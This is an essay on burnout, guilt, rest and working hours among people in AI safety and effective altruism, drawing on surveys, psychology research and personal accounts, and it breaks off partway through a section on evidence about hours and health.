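# Avoiding burnout and sustaining motivation in AI safety work

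## What burnout is and how common it is in AI safety work

AI safety work aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The people who do it include machine-learning researchers, policy analysts, campaigners and the staff who keep their organisations running. Some work at the companies that build the most capable AI systems, others in non-profits, universities or government. Many came to the field through effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. Many of them regard advanced AI as an existential risk (x-risk), a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future.

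Burnout is exhaustion, detachment from work and reduced effectiveness after prolonged job stress. Evidence on burnout in AI safety comes mostly from small surveys, personal essays and forum debate. More research exists on other occupations, especially health care, but even there psychologists disagree about what they are measuring.

### Burnout, tiredness and depression

The World Health Organization's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) gives the definition of burnout in ICD-11, the current edition of the International Classification of Diseases. It describes a syndrome that results from "chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed" and has three dimensions: exhaustion, mental distance from the job or cynicism about it, and reduced professional efficacy. ICD-11 lists burnout among the reasons, other than illness, that people contact health services, and does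 not classify it as a medical condition. The term applies only to work, so exhaustion from caring for a sick parent does not count as burnout in this sense.

The three dimensions come from the psychologist Christina Maslach, who began writing about burnout in the 1970s. *Job Burnout* (Maslach, Schaufeli and Leiter, 2001) calls them exhaustion, cynicism and inefficacy. Cynicism includes irritability, withdrawal, lost idealism and a negative view of the job, while inefficacy includes low morale and a sense of getting nothing done. In early models, overload first exhausts people, who then pull away from the work to protect themselves and later start to feel that they are failing at it.

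Exhaustion alone is not burnout. *Understanding the burnout experience* (Maslach and Leiter, 2016) points out that if it were, the word "burnout" would be unnecessary. The paper describes research that groups workers by their pattern of scores. Workers who are only exhausted, called "overextended", report a quite different experience of their workplace from those who score badly on all three dimensions of burnout. Workers who are only cynical come closer to full burnout. By that standard, a researcher who is worn out after a month of deadlines but still believes in the project is overextended, and may be in less trouble than a well-rested colleague who no longer sees the point of it.

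Depression is harder to separate from burnout. Maslach and Leiter hold that burnout is tied to a particular job, whereas depression affects the whole of a person's life. They grant that the two are linked. In a Finnish study that followed people over time, each predicted later changes in the other. In *Beliefs about burnout*, Bianchi and Schonfeld (2024) doubt that burnout and depression are distinct at all. They argue that job-related depression is still depression, just as job-related back pain is still back pain. They also argue that the parts of a syndrome should occur together, yet in dozens of studies exhaustion correlates more strongly with depressive symptoms than with cynicism or inefficacy, the other supposed components of burnout.

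Maslach and Leiter answer some of this by pointing out that one study that found a correlation of 0.77 between burnout and depression used two questionnaires made up mainly of questions about fatigue. With Maslach's own questionnaire, the correlations between exhaustion and various depression scales run from about 0.3 to 0.6. The same point somewhat weakens the clustering evidence, since a depression scale with questions about tiredness will correlate with exhaustion even if burnout and depression are separate conditions. But fatigue is a real symptom of depression, and a scale that left it out would measure depression badly, so it seems unresolved whether the two are separate.

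Bianchi and Schonfeld warn that people who think of themselves as burnt out may not seek treatment for depression, and untreated depression can end in suicide. Anyone whose low mood persists outside work, or who has thoughts of self-harm, has reason to see a doctor, whether the problem is burnout or depression.

Bianchi and Schonfeld also question the part of the definition that names stress at work as the cause. They cite a meta-analysis of 48 longitudinal studies, with 26,319 participants, in which job stressors such as workload had only small effects on burnout. The evidence that burnout leads to more job stress was stronger than the evidence for the reverse. Small average effects are compatible with large ones for a few people in extreme jobs, so long hours may still be a cause, but it is unwise to assume they are the whole explanation.

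Researchers also disagree about how severe symptoms must be to count as burnout. Many studies used cut-off scores for Maslach's questionnaire that simply split early samples of workers into thirds, and Maslach and her co-authors have since withdrawn them. One review found 142 definitions of burnout in 182 studies of physicians. In a national study of nearly 7,000 American surgical trainees, the share with burnout ranged from 3% to 91% depending on the definition. Bianchi and Schonfeld write that "nobody knows" how widespread burnout is in the general population.

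### Why rest is hard to justify

Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone within a decade, and that more work would make this slightly less likely, has trouble justifying a weekend off. Luisa Rodriguez described the reasoning to Spencer Greenberg on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that address large global problems. She said that every moment spent on board games or a holiday is a moment not spent on reducing the risk.

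The argument is more pressing for people with short timelines, who expect AI to match or exceed humans at most work within a few years. Those years may look like the most important of their careers, and Rodriguez mentioned people who wonder for this reason whether to delay having children or not have them.

The work is also never finished. A hospital shift ends at a fixed hour, but someone trying to protect all of humanity has no set stopping point, and more effort always seems possible. A respondent to Greenberg's survey wrote that because the need is effectively unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough".

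People in AI safety also often have friends, housemates and colleagues who all work in the field, so an evening off can turn into more talk about work. Greenberg, who lives in New York, recalled visits to the San Francisco Bay Area when it seemed impossible to have a conversation that was not about AI, even at social events. Such circles can develop overwork norms, shared expectations that reward long hours and self-sacrifice as signs of commitment. Greenberg suspected that some people compete over who can work hardest, though nobody wanted a contest. Disagreements are also harder on friendships. Therapists told Rodriguez of patients who could no longer relate well to close friends because they differed on a question both thought vital. Rodriguez had in mind questions such as whether it is right to work for a leading AI company.

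### The 2026 survey

The most direct recent evidence is the survey that Greenberg's team ran for that conversation, which Rodriguez and Greenberg recorded in June 2026. The team surveyed people who work on existential risks, factory farming and building the EA community. Between about 60 and 110 people answered each question, since some questions were optional and some respondents dropped out. Rodriguez (2026) gives the number of respondents as approximately 80 in a written summary of the episode. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had spent less than ten years in their field.

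Respondents chose from a list of psychological challenges, and the median respondent ticked six. The team also asked about the effects on their work.

| Challenge or effect | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off after work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a private fear of not being good enough for one's position) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry about the work | 54% |
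| At least moderate harm to effectiveness or productivity | 52% |
| Had considered cutting back or leaving | 45% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties connected to the work | 28% |
| Fear of death (their own or other people's) | 22% |

Very few respondents appeared to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depressive disorder. Rodriguez found this odd given that 45% had thought about cutting back or leaving, and asked whether the questionnaires for the two disorders had missed something. Greenberg replied that people can struggle a good deal without meeting the criteria for either. That seems right, and similarly, most of the 59% who reported "some experience" of burnout would probably not count as burnt out on a strict reading of Maslach's definition, though there is no way to check because nobody measured cynicism or inefficacy.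 Respondents used the word "burnout" as they understood it, and Greenberg noted that it might mean lost motivation to one person and being too stressed to function to another. "Some experience" could also include a bad spell several years ago.

The list may have pushed the figures up. When the team asked people to describe their difficulties in their own words, about 9% brought up fear of death, though 22% had ticked it. About 13% brought up loneliness or relationship problems, though 32% had ticked loneliness and 28% relationship problems. People tick things that are true of them but not much on their minds. Greenberg gave no such comparison for burnout, but the gap may well exist there too. The sample is also small. Even a random sample of 60 to 110 people would have a margin of error of roughly nine to twelve percentage points, so the order of the items between 54% and 60% means very little.

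The sample was also not random, since people chose whether to answer. Those who felt psychological strain were probably more likely to answer a survey about it, but the people the work hurt most may have already left or lacked the energy to respond. The podcast gave no separate figures for AI safety, and a researcher who worries about future AI systems probably has somewhat different troubles from a campaigner who watches slaughterhouse footage.

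There was no comparison group either. Bianchi and Schonfeld mention a Gallup survey that put burnout as high as 76% among American workers, and an often repeated figure of about 50% for American physicians. They trust neither number. Still, the 59% falls between the two, and anyone who used it to argue that this kind of work is unusually damaging would have to explain why. The finding on switching off is easier to take at face value, because people can observe this in themselves on an ordinary evening.

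Some respondents said their anxiety fell once they started working on the problem, because doing even something small was easier to bear than passive dread. Rodriguez gave no percentage for this, and the survey probably could not have produced one. As she recalled, respondents rated how difficult the work had been for their mental health on a scale that started at zero, and a couple complained that they had no way to say it had helped.

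### Earlier surveys of effective altruists

The 2022 EA Survey, a general survey of the movement, let people report that EA had either improved or worsened their mental health. About 37% of respondents said it had improved, 36% said EA had made no difference, and 16% said it had worsened. Wise, Low and Darnell (2025), in *Positive effects of EA on mental health*, take this as light evidence that EA is neutral or good for most people who engage with it. They also report no significant difference between respondents who focused on present-day causes and "longtermists", who prioritize the far future and so, very often, risks from AI. This is the survey's closest result to one about AI safety, but it is a weak proxy because many longtermists do other work. Highly engaged members were more likely than others to report a change, whether better or worse, and their answers may be a better guide than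 the average to people who have made a career of EA.

Wise and her co-authors work on the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, so they have a stake in the findings, but they openly acknowledge the weaknesses. People who left EA after a bad experience did not fill in the survey. They know of no study comparing effective altruists with similar people outside the movement. Concern about existential risk has also grown since 2022, so the findings may be out of date.

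Readers of the forum version of Wise and colleagues also suggested that people tend to overrate the benefits of whatever they have chosen to do, as smokers may with smoking. Low accepted that the true distribution could well be more negative. But she had a reasonable reply to the concern that the data missed people who had left. If many people had a hard time for a couple of years and then quit, the long-standing members who remained should look better off than newcomers, but they look slightly worse off.

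Surveys devoted to mental health probably overstate how common mental health problems are in the EA community, while a general survey of people who stayed in it probably understates this. In a 2019 mental health survey, 45% of the 303 respondents had been diagnosed with at least one mental disorder, a share so high that either EA or the survey itself must have attracted people with such conditions. The *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* draw on 352 responses, with depression and anxiety the most common problems, but the survey was meant to learn about members who struggle, not to estimate how many there are.

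A newer survey may help. *How Are EAs Really Doing?* (Reason, Inga and Torres Latorre, 2026) invited effective altruists to answer questions on mental health and productivity for Rethink Wellbeing, which offers them programmes in cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured therapy that works by changing habits of thought and behaviour. Rethink Wellbeing closed the survey on 15 March and promised results for April or May. Web searches in early December 2026 found none, though search engines can miss a forum post for months. Even good results would describe effective altruists in general rather than people in AI safety specifically. For now nobody can say what share of people in AI safety are burnt out, or whether it is higher than in other demanding jobs. There is much better evidence that many of them find it hard to stop working and that a fair number have thought of leaving.

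People in the field draw different conclusions about what to do about burnout. Some recommend a sustainable pace, which a person can keep up for years without breaking down, and a shift from guilt-based motivation (working to escape the bad feeling of not doing enough) to intrinsic motivation (working because one cares about the result or the activity itself). Others argue that very high stakes and short timelines justify longer hours now, while the work matters most. A third group focuses on hope, neglected needs and working conditions rather than hours, arguing that a shorter week does little for someone who has lost faith in the work or has nobody to turn to.

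## The case for a steady pace and for motivation without guilt

People who recommend a steady pace claim that a person gets more done over the years by stopping before exhaustion sets in. They also claim that guilt is a bad way to motivate oneself. These claims are separate, since a researcher could stop at six every evening and feel guilty about it, or give up guilt and still work fourteen-hour days out of enthusiasm. Support for both comes mainly from people who overworked or relied on guilt, suffered for it and wrote about it afterwards. Their accounts are good evidence that these habits can cause harm, but poor evidence of how often they do.

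### Limits set in advance

Julia Wise, a social worker by training, argued in 2015 that effective altruists could learn from how nurses, therapists and clergy protect themselves. Training in these professions often includes warnings about burnout and "compassion fatigue", and Wise's employer asked every job applicant about self-care. As an intern at a psychiatric hospital, Wise once told a young patient that she had to leave for the evening, and he answered sadly that he didn't get to go home. She asked her supervisor whether she should have stayed. The supervisor said no, because someone would always want her to stay, and she could not do the job well if she came in worn out from the day before.

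Wise connects this with "boundaried generosity", a phrase from an author on burnout that means giving your best up to a set point and then stopping. People who choose that point beforehand don't have to decide at five o'clock whether one more client matters more than dinner. Wise handles money the same way. Because she has set a budget, she doesn't have to ask at every checkout whether she should donate the money instead.

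This argument supports having a limit but gives little guidance on where to set it. Wise went home after eight hours, but someone who chose eleven would get the same relief from deciding in advance. Wise adds that some of the highest achievers she knows in EA take sleep seriously and enjoy their time off. But this is her impression of people she knows, and it doesn't show whether they achieve a lot because they rest or have time to rest because they work fast.

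In *Cheerfully* (2013) Wise describes an earlier period in which she had set no such limit. She had decided that having children would be immoral, because they would take time and money from better causes. Her father said this didn't sound like a life that would make her happy, and she told him, "My happiness is not the point." A few years later she was bitter and miserable, and saw the rest of her life as more of an obligation than a joy. She and her husband then set aside enough money to be able to raise a child. Her journal shows that her outlook changed at once, before they knew whether they would ever have one. (They now have three, and her husband has written that such trade-offs stopped being a major source of stress more than ten years ago.)

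Wise thinks some people could give up parenthood without much pain, and that most people have something else they could not give up. She does not consider sacrifice a mistake, but she advises people to test what they can do cheerfully and to stop when a sacrifice makes them bitter. People in AI safety who wonder whether to put off having children face a similar question, but a delay of a few years is a smaller loss than never having them, at least for those young enough to wait.

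One reader of Wise disagreed. This person felt guilty about most of their life and believed they owed the world a great deal. They experienced the debt as a burden but also as "a sense of self and empowerment", and giving it up would have felt like a betrayal.

### Soares on replacing guilt

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, has made the fullest attempt to motivate people without guilt. In *Replacing guilt*, Soares, posting as So8res (2015), wrote that guilt or shame motivates many people, especially effective altruists. Some binge on television, then work furiously the next day to make up for it. Others feel guilty whenever they stop working before they are exhausted. The series of posts that followed, also called *Replacing Guilt*, aims to remove guilt as a motive "entirely" and replace it with intrinsic motivation.

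Soares begins with people who feel vaguely guilty after a day of video games but had nothing else they would rather have done. He thinks many of them have talked themselves into believing that nothing matters, or that nobody really acts for the sake of others. They need to find something to fight for. In *A summary of every Replacing Guilt post*, Akash describes the method as looking at what is bad in the world and wanting it to be different, which turns the vague guilt into guilt about something specific. Most people in AI safety have already done this and struggle with the next step instead.

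That step is to stop doing things because one "should". Soares thinks the word hides the reasons for an action and turns a choice into a test of character. Someone who wakes up ill and thinks "I should get medicine before work" must either run a tiresome errand or be a bad person. If they instead think "if I got medicine, I'd feel better at work", they can weigh the errand against the benefit and may reasonably skip it. Soares suggests promising never to do anything merely because one should, and then noticing what one feels. A friend of his could not make herself clean her room and feared that without force it would stay dirty. Soares answered that either she would find she didn't mind the mess, or it would bother her and she would clean it because she wanted to.

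The experiment could go badly when people apply it to altruism. Soares admits that some people will do less good once they stop giving in to social pressure, and that others may go through a spell of self-indulgence first. He expects these losses to be smaller than the good the world now loses when people come to resent their altruism as an imposed duty. This is a guess, because nobody has followed a group of people through the experiment and measured how much good they did.

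Motivation without guilt also involves accepting human limits. In *Not yet gods*, Soares observes that people berate themselves as if they had complete control over their own minds. Another post in the series gives the example of a person who starts a video at 11:30 p.m., meaning to be asleep by midnight. People in this position tend to blame their weak willpower at midnight, but the post argues that it is more useful to blame the real choice, made at 11:30, when not starting would have been much easier. Akash concludes from this that people should sometimes plan as if they had no willpower.

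In his post *Rest in motion*, Soares says he used to picture his work as a finite list with rest at the end, so each new email or software bug pushed rest further away and wore him down a little. Because the list never ends, he recommends thinking of life as a set of streams, including work, chores, friends, health and rest, and moving through all of them "as fast as is sustainable, and no faster". Rest is then something a person does in due proportion, whatever state the world is in. He also denies that idleness is the natural state and all work a painful departure from it, since most people soon find inaction boring. This will sound right to people who like their jobs, but it is less useful to someone who is already exhausted and may find doing nothing quite appealing.

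### Guilt as a threat that has failed

Soares's most original argument compares guilt to a threat. Suppose a man vows to break the legs of anyone who steals his food. If the others believe him, nobody steals and he never has to fight. If he makes the same vow about anyone who looks at him funny, he may have to fight every day, and he ought to ask whether his threats are working. Guilt also works when the prospect of it is enough to prevent the act. Most people would feel terrible if they kidnapped a baby, so they don't do it and never feel the guilt. But if someone feels guilty every week about watching television instead of working, the threat isn't changing their behavior, and they suffer the guilt each time. Guilt makes it harder to work, the lost work brings more guilt, and the person can eventually collapse.

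When a problem keeps recurring, Soares suggests replacing guilt with experiments. The person asks what set off the last binge, tries a change, and treats the next failure as information about what doesn't work. Sometimes it makes sense to leave a bad habit alone for now because fixing it would take more effort than it saves.

The argument has a gap, because guilt that someone feels once a week may still have prevented lapses on the other six days, much as speeding fines can slow traffic even though some drivers keep paying them. Frequent guilt suggests that the deterrent is unreliable, but it could still be better than none. Soares would reply that frantic work driven by fear of guilt is no more productive than work a person wants to do, even before counting the collapses. If true, that would answer the objection, but his only evidence is his own experience and observation.

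Partway through the series, Soares reported that three people had told him he had broken their motivation. One cared less about what they were working on, another could no longer force themselves to work, and the third could no longer use guilt to motivate themselves. He replied that he had partly intended this, because guilt does harm in the long run, but that he meant to replace people's motivation and had not yet finished. It is hard to judge the size of the risk from three complaints among an unknown number of readers. Still, anyone with a grant report due next month might want to find another source of motivation before giving up guilt.

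Soares wants to replace guilt with a drive that comes from caring about what happens to the world. In the later posts, he asks readers to look at how bad things are without softening it and to turn the pain into resolve, but not to let their mood follow the state of the world. In Akash's summary, a person should become grim when hard work is immediately ahead and lighten up when it is time to recover. Soares also recommends "desperation", which means fighting for something with everything one has. A reader could easily drop guilt and then overwork out of desperation, and the series' only protection against that is its earlier advice about pace.

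In *The missing mood about EA guilt*, Ajeya Cotra, who researches risks from AI, objects to the whole campaign against guilt. Guilt has caused some of the most painful experiences of her life, but she would not choose to be someone who didn't feel it. She accepts that some effective altruists would have more impact with less guilt, but thinks people say so without checking whether it is true of the person they are talking to. She also questions whether the discussion has lost sight of morality. Most people in history supported slavery, and a person who wants to do better than that may have real failures to feel guilty about. Much of Soares's practical advice still holds, because a failure can deserve guilt and still be easier to fix by experiment. But Cotra's objection is a reason not to tell people that guilt must be harming their work.

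### Greenberg's advice on fear and motivation

Spencer Greenberg was more cautious on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026, granting that self-criticism often works. He borrowed a distinction from Stephen Zerfas, a guest on his podcast, between "dirty fuel", which is driving oneself by harshness, and "clean fuel", which is motivation without the psychological harm. Many high achievers rely on dirty fuel and are afraid to give it up because it is how they have always got things done. Greenberg therefore advises against switching all at once. He suggests trying other motives on small, low-stakes tasks and seeing whether the work gets done as well. For example, one might work with a partner, promise oneself a reward or look for the part of a project that is interesting. This seems a better start than Soares's promise never to act on a "should", since a failed trial wastes only an afternoon.

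Sometimes people look for a better motive and don't find one. Rodriguez gave the example of studying a subject only because people might judge her for not knowing it. Greenberg said that if she found no other reason, that was worth knowing too.

Greenberg treats fear in a similar way. Constant alertness keeps the body prepared for drastic action, which is bad for both health and work. Even an Olympic athlete who cared only about winning would take days off and vary the training, because straining the body to its limit every day does not produce the best performance. The analogy supports regular rest, but it does not show how much a desk worker needs, because coaches can measure an athlete's recovery far better than anyone can measure a policy researcher's.

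Greenberg recommends a thought experiment for people who feel that terror is the only proportionate response to the risk of extinction. It comes from David Burns, a psychiatrist who helped popularise CBT. They imagine a magic dial that controls how much of an emotion they feel, and decide where to set their fear. Burns found that patients sometimes resisted treatment because they thought the therapist wanted to bring the feeling down to zero, which seemed wrong to them. The dial lets them choose the level themselves. Rodriguez had just said she was still drawn to constant fear as the correct way to feel, but when asked about the dial, she immediately said she would turn her fear down a long way, though not to zero.

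News about AI keeps many people afraid. Greenberg subscribes to a service that sends one general news story a day. He accepts that people who work on AI need more than that, and advises them to pick a few trusted sources, rely on those for what matters and ignore social media. Trusting their sources makes it easier to stop checking. Exposure to a fear often makes people braver, but he doubts that constantly checking the news does. A friend of his flies regularly and remains terrified, because he studies the weather reports and cancels whenever they look doubtful. The friend has learned that flying is safe if he is vigilant. Rodriguez pointed out that flying really is safe, while advanced AI may not be. But reading every update doesn't make anyone safer, and Greenberg estimated that at least 97% of the time a worrying article only reminds people of a danger they already knew about.

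Many people also scroll through social media to rest, but end up more tense than before. Greenberg suggests replacing the scrolling with something that meets the same need and that they will be glad to have done, such as a walk or a call with a friend. Replacing it with more work fails because work doesn't meet the need for rest.

These tools are partly meant to break a cycle of frantic, anxious work and burnt-out procrastination, which one respondent to Greenberg's 2026 survey described. Greenberg calls the cycle understandable but ineffective for both altruistic goals and happiness. When asked what they would tell a newcomer, many respondents recommended a sustainable approach, friends outside the field and action at the first signs of trouble, such as poor sleep or waking up stressed every day. *Sustained effort, potential, and obligation*, a forum post from January 2022, also favours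 a sustainable level of effort but accepts that very urgent work can justify a short period of severe strain.

### Settling in for a long war

In 2025, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, which organises protests over the dangers of AI, argued for a steady pace. Elmore thinks many people always keep the urgency of extinction in mind because they half believe that refusing to live normally is a way of fighting the threat. Calmer people then seem less serious to their friends. She also rejects "heroic responsibility", the idea that there must be some way for one person to fix the problem alone.

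Elmore's main complaint is that panic leads people to choose bad projects. People who come to PauseAI US often grow impatient with protests, which start small and need a lot of cooperation. They would rather try for a viral video, which one person can make in days but Elmore expects to achieve little. She suspects that some repeat "three years" to themselves as a promise that the struggle will soon end, in success or in death, and that the most burnt out begin to see an upside in dying. She wants people to settle in for a "long war" and live good lives while they do their part. Her own strategy takes perhaps three to six years longer than impatient people would like, but it brings benefits along the way.

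A commenter asked whether this meant that no one should work on the scenarios with the shortest timelines. The respondent asked in turn whether people focused on those scenarios were actually working on them, or panicking and talking themselves out of real work because it would take too long. The respondent added that if nothing useful could be finished within three years, people should certainly stop wasting time on those scenarios and do things that take longer.

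Elmore's argument only partly answers the commenter, because it doesn't address projects that could achieve something useful in three years. A security engineer or a legislative aide may well have one. The argument best suits Elmore's own line of work, since public movements take years to build. It also concerns judgement more than working hours, so a person could calmly choose a two-year project and work very hard on it without doing anything she criticises.

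### Rest as a means and rest as an end

Most of these writers say that rest makes people more effective. This is the easiest argument to offer someone who feels that every free hour leads to more deaths, but it has a serious weakness. If rest matters only because it makes work possible, then any rest beyond what the work requires is a waste, and a conscientious person will try to rest no more than that.

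In *Aiming for the minimum of self-care is dangerous*, an engineer named Tessa recounts trying to get by on the minimum of self-care. She had read *Cheerfully* and *Replacing Guilt* and accepted that constant misery could not last, but she still questioned how much leisure that justified. She logged her time in half-hour blocks and cancelled plans with friends unless they could work side by side. Alongside a full-time job, she was coordinating volunteers for a conference and running biosecurity events, and she felt worthless. In mid-2018 she had a breakdown and spent a month under her family's supervision. She says the mindset was one cause among several.

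She gives several reasons not to aim for the minimum amount of self-care. The target keeps moving, because someone who manages on seven hours of sleep has learned only that their minimum is seven or less, and will be tempted to try six and a half. Falling below the minimum is harmful, and the warning signs are easy to dismiss. Tessa still believed she was spending too long looking after herself when she was severely depressed. A person living at the minimum also has nothing in reserve when a friend moves away or, as happened to Tessa, a psychiatrist changes their medication.

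One reader replied that people could still minimise leisure as long as they left a safety margin. Tessa agreed that this was a possible lesson, but thought most people who tried it would hurt themselves for little gain. Some projects do a hundred or a thousand times as much good as others, so choosing the right thesis topic matters far more than finishing in four years instead of five. This is a good point about where to put one's attention, but it doesn't quite remove the pressure, because someone who has already chosen the best topic can still wonder whether to work on Saturday.

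Tyler Alterman, who helped to build several early EA organisations, tried using leisure as a safety margin, but it did not help. He had worked twelve to fourteen hours a day, including weekends, because he thought that in the time it took to watch a film he could raise enough money to save a child. When he began to tire, he learned that even very driven people make time for fun, so he went back to films, poetry and dancing as maintenance. But part of him kept wanting these activities to refresh him faster, and while dancing he wondered how to dance usefully. None of it restored him, and he was severely depressed for most of 2018 to 2021. He tried the usual treatments but dreaded recovery, because once he was well he would have to turn himself back into a tool.

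Alterman came to think he had made a philosophical mistake by assuming that some outside authority obliged him to help. When he looked for that authority, he found only his own wish for others to flourish, which he held alongside his wishes for love and music. He valued all of these for their own sake. He decided that dance breaks had done him good while he was planning a conference because everyone had thrown themselves into the dancing. His account is one man's reconstruction of a long illness, and his philosophy may have contributed less to it than he thinks, since he also had a painful gut condition that began about nine months after the burnout and made things worse.

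Two readers raised deeper objections to Alterman. One, who believes in objective moral truths, argued that a person's own joys matter no more than anyone else's, and that pursuing them is justified only because human psychology requires it. This brings back the instrumental view, and Alterman's argument gives someone who sincerely holds that view little reason to abandon it. The other, who had been through something similar, distrusted the common reassurance that people who stop treating their lives as instruments end up doing more good anyway, saying it had "the flavour of a trick". To value other things for their own sake, people have to accept that they might really do less good.

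That seems correct, and the more candid versions of this view accept it. Soares says in *Rest in motion* that rest is "part of the goal", because people care about their own comfort and because they need rest to do other things. Wise titled a 2019 post "You have more than one goal, and that's fine". On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Greenberg said that people who must justify everything by its impact are under great pressure to deceive themselves. They end up claiming they see their friends to stay productive, when they see them because they love them.

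People who value rest for itself still have to decide how much to take. Wise's fixed stopping time helps because they can decide in advance and no longer have to justify each evening off. But they have to choose that time, and the choice depends partly on their beliefs about timelines. Alterman concedes in a half-joking footnote that people who expect disaster within a few years might still approve of burning out the most dedicated people.

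## Whether high stakes and short timelines justify longer hours

Someone who expects the next few years to decide how AI turns out may feel that advice about keeping a steady pace doesn't apply to their situation. If only a few years matter, it could be better to get as much done as possible in that time and recover later.

### The case for longer hours

In 2022 a contributor to the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists, urged people who work 30 to 40 hours a week to experiment with 60, arguing that the most productive week may be a long one. The contributor thought most research on working hours was poor and trusted anecdotes more. Chief executives, for example, often work more than 50 hours a week, and famous writers and artists tend to describe long days and strict routines. Niel Bowerman of 80,000 Hours spent 45 to 60 hours a week in the office, though his time tracker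 recorded only about 35 to 40 of them as work.

Long hours early in a career may also speed up learning. Someone who completes more projects finds out sooner which of their ideas work, so the extra effort can benefit them for years even if it adds little to their output at the time.

The boldest argument for longer hours is that they may improve a person's small chance of being exceptional. If someone at the 99th percentile of performance does a hundred times as much good as someone at the 90th, most of anyone's expected impact lies in that chance, and a higher risk of burnout may be worth accepting to improve it. But this assumes that longer hours do improve it. Exceptional people may work long hours because they have unusual stamina or because the work is going well, and few people collect anecdotes from those who worked the same hours and collapsed. Studying only the people who succeeded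 doesn't show how often long hours lead to success, so this bias matters a good deal even for people aiming to be exceptional, though the contributor thought it mattered less for them.

The contributor conceded that people seem unable to do intellectual work for as many hours as other work. Paul Graham, a programmer and start-up investor, could manage about five hours a day of harder writing or programming, but could work "all the time" when running a company. The philosopher Will MacAskill guessed that the first three hours provide two-thirds of the value of an eight-hour day. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that working harder often adds at most about 25% to a person's output, and that larger gains come from deciding what to skip. The contributor therefore recommended the experiment mainly to people in operations, entrepreneurship and community-building,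 which leaves out much of AI safety research. The contributor also suggested trying stimulants such as modafinil or Adderall, but commenters warned that these can cause anxiety or make people feel productive without getting more done, and that they would probably be a huge mistake for anyone with a history of mood disorders.

A similar argument took place in 2025 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, under a post called *Consider chilling out in 2028*. A commenter, Ben, had been working about as hard as he knew how since 2015. He worked 50 to 70 hours a week, took two to four weeks of holiday a year, and expected to do much the same if AI turned out to be fifteen years further off. A critic, who had said the same things as Ben before burning out, urged him to take all his holiday. The critic argued that people can work more than 40 hours a week for about twelve weeks before it backfires,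 and that at a steady 70 hours they get less done in total. Two more weeks off would make up for the lost work time if they made the other 48 weeks just over 4% more productive.

Another commenter defended Ben. Seventy hours a week is about two-thirds of a person's waking time, and with two to four weeks of holiday it seemed to this commenter "a non-crazy default if it feels good". Rest may well improve performance, but the improvement also has to outweigh the lost working hours. The commenter worked around 60 hours a week and had kept up such a pace for far longer than twelve weeks.

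The defender was right about what the critic needed to show. The critic appealed to a "robust" literature in organisational psychology, but the research others have found is much weaker.

### Evidence on hours, output and health

Lynette Bye, who coaches effective altruists on productivity, searched for studies of how much people can usefully work and found only two data sets on total hours. One covered 1,114 chief executives, among whom a 10% longer week went with 3.3% higher company productivity, though this correlation may arise because growing companies keep their chief executives at the office longer. The other came from factories in the First World War. From these, Bye guessed that the value of an extra hour drops steeply at around 40 to 50 hours a week and turns negative somewhere between 50 and 70. She put more weight on reports from productive people, who usually told her they did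 three to five hours of intense work a day plus several hours of easier work. Most of the people she knew who focused for eight to twelve hours a day were chronically stressed about their work, but she couldn't tell whether the hours caused the stress or the other way round.

Bye also found a study that bears on the claim about learning. Postmen who practised typing for one hour a day needed about 35 hours to learn the keyboard, while those who did two two-hour sessions a day needed about 50. But the intensive group finished in 12 days instead of 35. Practising for more hours to finish sooner might be worthwhile for someone who expects short timelines.

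*The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014) reanalysed 122 weekly records of hours and output for four groups of wartime munitions workers, about 210 people, at a large factory in the English Midlands. Average weekly hours ranged from 24 to 72.5. Below 49 hours, output rose in proportion to hours. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and output peaked at about 63 hours. Workers produced roughly as much in 56 hours as in 70. For a given number of hours, working without a day of rest reduced output by about 10%. A week of six eight-hour days therefore produced slightly more than a week of seven ten-hour days.

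Few of the weeks in the data exceeded the estimated peak, so Pencavel prefers the more guarded conclusion that above 60 hours output barely responds to hours. The figures may also understate fatigue, because they leave out workers who were off sick. For researchers, the study is decent evidence that a limit exists but weak evidence about where it is. A tired researcher may choose a bad experiment and not find out for months, whereas a shell-maker's fatigue reduces output that same week. On the other hand, researchers can switch between tasks and don't have to do heavy physical work. At least for factory work, the data count against the critic's claim that output suffers soon after hour 40.

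Long hours also seem to damage health. The World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization combined studies that compared people working at least 55 hours a week with people working 35 to 40. Pega, Náfrádi and colleagues (2021) report in *Global, regional, and national burdens of ischemic heart disease and stroke* that the longer hours were associated with a 17% higher risk of dying from ischaemic heart disease (22 studies, 339,680 participants) and a 35% higher risk of stroke (7 studies, 162,644 participants). For 49 to 54 hours, the reviewers found only limited evidence of a higher stroke risk and inadequate evidence to draw a conclusion about heart disease, so 50 hours is not known to be safe.

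These observational studies adjusted for age, sex and social class, but people who work 55 hours a week may differ in other ways. If the effect is real, there is no clear reason why researchers would be exempt because they work at desks. But most of the people Greenberg surveyed were at an age when strokes are rare, so a 35% increase in risk adds little absolute risk over the next few years. People who think AI might kill them within the decade probably won't change their hours because of that risk, though they might if they expected to live to seventy.

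In the largest trial of a shorter week, companies in six countries moved staff to a four-day week on full pay for six months, after spending about eight weeks cutting unnecessary meetings and other wasted time. The trial included 2,896 employees and 141 companies, according to Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier* (2025). Average burnout fell from 2.83 to 2.38 on a scale of 1 to 5, as The Jerusalem Post reported, and well-being was still high twelve months after the start. The control companies had shown interest in the trial but had not gone through with it, lead author Wen Fan explained in Gizmodo's *New study bolsters public health case for a four day work week*.

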